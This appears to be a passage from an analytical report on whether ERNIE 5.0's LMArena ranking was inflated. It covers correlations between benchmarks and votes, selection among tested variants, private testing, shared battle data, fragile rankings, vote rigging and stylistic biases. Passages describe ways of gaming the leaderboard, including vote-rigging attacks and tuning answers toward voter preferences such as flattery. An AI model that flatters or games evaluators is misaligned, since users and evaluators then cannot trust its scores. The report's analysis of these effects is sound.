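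Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare math tests and votes more directly in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same small NVIDIA model, tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks and let people compare them in anonymous battles. The benchmark results as a whole agreed fairly well with the votes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For the math tests, the correlation was 0.10 on AIME 2026 and −0.30 on HMMT. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the votes.

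With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could arise by chance, so these numbers don't prove that math ability and votes are unrelated. Also, only 12 percent of the votes were on math questions. The model with the highest AIME score had an unusual handicap too, because it reasoned at such length that 8.6 percent of its answers hit the limit and were cut off. There is no sign that the models near ERNIE on LMArena had this problem.

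WildBench and Arena-Hard correlated most closely with people's votes, at 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. Both use a language model to judge answers to chat prompts. This may help explain ERNIE's high overall rank, because its best benchmark results were in following instructions, which matters in almost any conversation. But it doesn't explain why ERNIE ranked so high in math in particular.

Huang and colleagues also showed that a model can gain votes with little gain in accuracy. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points relative to the NVIDIA reference model, even with style control, while its benchmark results barely changed. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Very short answers had been its main fault, so the longer ones may well have been more useful.

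LMArena's style control removes some of these effects, but the votes still don't measure accuracy. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more varied vocabulary did better, and LMArena's four style terms don't cover this. A typical difference in vocabulary variety between two answers was associated with 16.8 percent higher odds of winning, or about 27 Arena points. Adjusting for style, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better guide to capability.

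Jung and colleagues studied votes cast before ERNIE 5.0 existed, so it is a guess that its math answers were unusually well written. The human experts who judged its answers during development could have improved its explanations as well as its math.

#### Chance, or a different ERNIE

Chance is enough to explain much of the gap. With 315 votes, a model whose true math score was 1,460 could have reached 1,487 without extraordinary luck. Chance is less convincing as the whole explanation, because ERNIE 5.1 is similarly strong in math.

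The votes and the benchmarks may also be for different versions of ERNIE. Baidu's results label the model only "ERNIE 5.0". The results include Gemini 3 Pro, so Baidu completed the comparison after that model's release on November 18, 2025. The ERNIE version Baidu tested could still be older or newer than ERNIE-5.0-0110.

Baidu reports text, image and audio results under the same name, which suggests it tested a general version. ERNIE-5.0-0110 may instead have been developed from the separate text version, which VentureBeat reported was stronger on language tasks than the general preview in November. If so, ERNIE-5.0-0110 may have been better at math than Baidu's published scores suggest.

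But the improvement would have to be large. To match GPT-5 on HMMT, ERNIE-5.0-0110 would have needed to solve four more problems than the version Baidu tested. Between the November preview and the version in Baidu's report, the AIME score rose by 4 points, or about one problem, and different test conditions could explain part of that.

Baidu could settle the question of versions by publishing AIME and HMMT scores for ERNIE-5.0-0110. LMArena could grade the answers in ERNIE's 315 math battles, as Jung and colleagues did for the 2025 votes, to find out whether voters were rewarding correct math.

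## Could the way models are tested have raised ERNIE's score?

The way models are tested probably raised ERNIE's score, though only by a few points. Baidu put four versions of ERNIE 5.0 on the text leaderboard in ten weeks, and the one that made headlines in January 2026 had the highest reported score. Even if all four had been equally good, the highest of their scores would have been about 5 to 7 points too high on average. Private tests could have raised the score further, but outsiders can't see how many Baidu ran.

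### Four versions in ten weeks

| Version | Joined the text leaderboard | Reported score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview-1022 | November 7, 2025 | 1,432 ±13 | 2,132 |
| Preview-1103 | December 9, 2025 | – | – |
| Preview-1203 | December 22, 2025 | 1,451 | – |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | January 14, 2026 | 1,460 ±9 | 4,813 |

The dates come from Arena's changelog. Aigazine reported the figures for Preview-1022, and Pandaily reported the score of Preview-1203. The Decoder reported the January score, and AI CERTs gave its interval and vote count.

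Preview-1022 entered in a tie for second place, and later reports placed it 24th. Much of that drop came from LMArena's switch to ranking models by score. By score alone, the preview would have been about 11th on the day it joined, so the switch accounts for about 9 of the 22 places it lost. Seven strong rivals then joined between November 17 and 26: Gemini 3 Pro and two versions each of Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. If all seven scored higher, they pushed the preview down to about 18th. Kimi-K2-Thinking may have been an eighth. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* placed it above ERNIE, although the changelog doesn't list it.

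The other five or six places would have to come from new votes lowering the preview's score. The top ten models in October were about 2 points apart on average, so a drop of roughly 10 points would be enough, which is within the preview's 13-point margin of error. This split assumes the 24th-place ranking dates from late November or later. If it dates from before November 17, the new rivals can't have caused the fall, and the preview's first score must have been much too high.

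Preview-1203's 1,451 points would already have put Baidu around eighth to tenth place in December, although Pandaily was wrong to report that the model led the whole leaderboard. ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored 9 points higher, which changed Baidu's position very little and is no more than that version's margin of error.

The 28-point rise from Preview-1022 to ERNIE-5.0-0110 is harder to explain by luck, because the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points. Baidu probably improved the model between October and January, although LMArena's new data pipeline may account for part of the rise.

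### What choosing the best score does

Suppose four versions are equally good, with a true score of 1,450, and each measured score has a standard error of 7 points, as it would with about 2,500 votes. The highest of the four measured scores will be 1.03 standard errors above the true score on average, so anyone who looks only at the best version will see about 1,457.

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate. The last column below uses a standard error of 4.6 points, which corresponds to ERNIE-5.0-0110's interval of ±9.

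| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, standard error 7 | Expected excess, standard error 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 16 points | 10 points |

Subtracting 5 to 7 points from ERNIE's 1,460 leaves 1,453 to 1,455. GPT-5.1-High had 1,457 in December, so ERNIE would have been eighth or ninth. The true correction is probably smaller, because the four versions don't seem to have been equally good. If the newest version was the best, luck played a smaller part in its getting the highest score.

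Baidu's four versions also appeared on the leaderboard in public, so anyone could see that earlier versions had scored 1,432 and 1,451 and treat the 1,460 with caution. With hidden tests, the public sees only the winning score and can't correct for the number of attempts. If a company always presents its newest version, regardless of its score, there is no selection. Some selection still happens in the news, since a January version with 1,440 points would hardly have made headlines as China's best.

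### Hidden versions

Baidu tested at least one version anonymously. Preview-1022 carried the "preliminary" label, which LMArena gives to models that first collected votes under a codename. It joined the leaderboard six days before Baidu opened its preview to the public. ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined eight days before its general release, so all 4,813 votes behind its January score were cast before that release. Arena's April 2026 rules allow such early listings if the company publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks.

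LMArena has permitted anonymous tests since at least 2024, when its *Chatbot Arena Policy* described them. *Celebrating Community Impact*, also from LMArena, counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models after the site's first two years. The controversy began over how many versions a company could test at once and whether it had to publish all the scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this using data on about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find hidden models, they collected 5,800 random battles from the site in early 2025, along with the models' answers about their identity. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. They also found 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka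 and none from academic laboratories.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after LMArena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

The study can't show whether the way models are tested raised ERNIE 5.0's score, because its data end half a year before the first preview. In those data, Meta, Google and Amazon were the heaviest users of private tests. LMArena gives the results of such tests only to the company concerned, so outsiders can't tell whether Baidu chose each of its four public versions from several hidden ones or had no hidden versions.

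#### How many points hidden tests add

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests from 0 to 50 variants with an average true score of 1,200. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above the average. The paper's summary of the simulation gives a larger gain, about 100 points from 10 variants.

LMArena rejected these numbers. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation mixes luck in the votes with real differences between variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

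LMArena's figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high by chance. For the highest-scoring of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, about four times the 6.3 points expected from chance. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from variants that are actually better.

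Whether that gain is unfair depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits if the company finds and releases its best variant. But comparisons between companies are less fair if one has had 27 attempts and another has had one. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a company whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger competitor if it tested several variants and the competitor submitted only one.

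"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports results from real submissions to LMArena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, since the margin of error on the difference is almost 30 points. But Cohere could have published only the higher score. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is slightly larger than its margin of error.

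Even in the extreme case where Baidu tested 50 equally good variants and published the best score, luck could have added only 10 to 16 points to ERNIE-5.0-0110's result. Without those 16 points, its score of 1,444 would still have ranked around 12th on December's scores, so luck could not have lifted a mediocre model to eighth place.

An advantage from lucky early votes also shrinks as more votes come in. By autumn, ERNIE had 36,162 votes, and the 4,813 from January made up only 13 percent of them. An initial excess of 11 points would have shrunk to about 1.5, so selection had almost no effect on ERNIE's autumn position.

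#### What LMArena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to state openly that every company may test several variants, and to mark retired models. It denied favoring large laboratories, pointing out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it also defended private testing, arguing that it is good that companies can adapt their models to the preferences of millions of people.

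LMArena also planned to call a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, whereas the "preliminary" label LMArena introduced on September 18, 2025, applies to any model it first tested anonymously.

Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting each company to perhaps three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules adopt neither proposal. A company can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and there is no fixed limit on variants. Readers can therefore tell from the preliminary label that a score may change, but not how many versions the company tried.

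### Battles as training data

Companies also learn from the data that battles produce. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles on its busiest day, while Reka's highest share was 3.3 percent.

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it understood the study to claim. The study puts fully open-source models at 8.9 percent, and adding its open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more pleasant to use.

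More data helps partly because visitors' prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues analyzed 197,217 single-message conversations that the site had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20 percent of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7 percent of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a small model three times, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the examples taken from LMArena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate against Llama rose with the share of LMArena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. The LMArena data therefore taught the model to answer LMArena-style prompts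 without adding general knowledge.

LMArena objected that a language model judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have judged them. The experiment also started from a weak model with much room to improve. A company that already trains on many chat conversations would presumably gain less.

Baidu could have used its own battles in this way, since LMArena shares conversations from private tests to help companies improve their models, but it had relatively few. In the experiment, the training run with the 30 percent mix processed about 166,000 examples, some 50,000 of them from LMArena. The two ERNIE previews with known totals had 4,736 and 9,727 votes even months later. Google and OpenAI had been collecting far more for years. Unequal access to data therefore probably hurt ERNIE's rank against Western models more than it helped.

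#### The changing mix of prompts

The share of Chinese prompts was 16.4 percent in March 2024 and 6.2 percent in January 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. Such changes could affect the score of a Chinese company's model. If ERNIE were 50 points stronger on Chinese prompts than on others (an invented figure), a change of 10 percentage points in their share would change its overall score by about 5 points.

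Retiring models can also distort scores. The study found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the order of the other three. This is unlikely to have affected ERNIE's eighth place much, because all eight leading models had joined within the previous two months and so had faced roughly the same mix of prompts.

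### How few votes decide a rank

A small number of votes can decide the order of the top models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the result.

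In a dataset of 57,477 votes from the site's early period, removing two was enough to change which model ranked first. Both were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses were very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry fit, so they had a large effect on GPT-4-1106-preview's score. Without them, it moved ahead of the related GPT-4-0125-preview into first place.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place |
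|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

MT-bench's ranking was by far the hardest to upset. It used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, and it compared only six models, which tends to leave larger gaps between them. As the basketball result illustrates, rankings of close competitors are fragile in any field.

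This is a worst case, because accidental data loss is very unlikely to remove exactly the two most influential votes. The result shows how close the two models were, which the usual confidence intervals already partly reflect. However, Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also change LMArena's interval-based ranks.

Removing one of ERNIE's wins against an equally strong opponent would have lowered its score by about 173.7 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 4,813), or 0.07 points. The 0.5 is the difference between the actual and expected results, and each of ERNIE's 4,813 battles adds about 0.25 to the weight of evidence behind the score. ERNIE led GPT-5.1-High by 3 points, so removing about 42 such wins, less than 1 percent of its votes, would have erased the lead. Removing 23 would have been enough if the fit had given ERNIE only a 10 percent chance of winning each one. Lowering its score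 by 10 points would have required removing about 140 wins against equally strong opponents.

### Planted and careless votes

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. A few hundred votes improved a model's rank when the attacker voted strategically in every battle. Because all the scores are calculated together, a vote against a close rival helps the favored model even in battles where it doesn't appear. This is more efficient than recognizing the model by its answers, perhaps through a hidden watermark, and voting for it whenever it appears, because the site had more than 190 models and any one of them appeared in only about 1 percent of battles.

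By the estimate above, about 140 extra wins would have raised ERNIE's score by 10 points in January. If ERNIE appeared in 1 percent of battles, someone using the obvious method would have needed to go through about 14,000 battles to get those wins. The study demonstrates a weakness but doesn't accuse any company of exploiting it. Besides its vote filters, LMArena has automatic bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). Planted votes from January would matter much less by autumn, when they would be a tiny part of ERNIE's total.

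Careless voters are a more ordinary problem. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* used 55,000 votes on 64 models. Huang and colleagues report from this line of research that replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones can move two models by up to five places. But that dataset had only about 1,700 battles per model, roughly a third of what ERNIE had in January.

Random votes don't favor any particular company either. If a tenth of all votes were random, every gap between models would shrink by about a tenth, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over ERNIE would appear as 26 points instead of 29. Random votes therefore make strong models look slightly weaker than they are, and could have helped ERNIE only by chance or by narrowing the gaps to the models above it.

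### Length, formatting and flattery

A company can also raise its score by giving the kind of answers voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be fitted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Those subjects are unusual. Singh and colleagues note that in one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

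Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a company testing a different version from the one it released. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and added the publicly available version as a separate entry. Arena's rules now require a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

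Preview-1022, the text variant VentureBeat described, was also a specialized version, but Baidu named it openly, and a text specialist is a reasonable entry for a text leaderboard. If ERNIE-5.0-0110 came from the same line, its score of 1,460 may still overstate how well the general model answered text prompts.

Style control should already have removed most of any advantage ERNIE gained from length and formatting. Flattery is harder to rule out because the basic correction doesn't account for tone. In Arena's test, very positive answers had a 100-point advantage. If a pleasant tone gave ERNIE even a tenth of that, the extra 10 points would be enough to lift a model from about tenth place to eighth.
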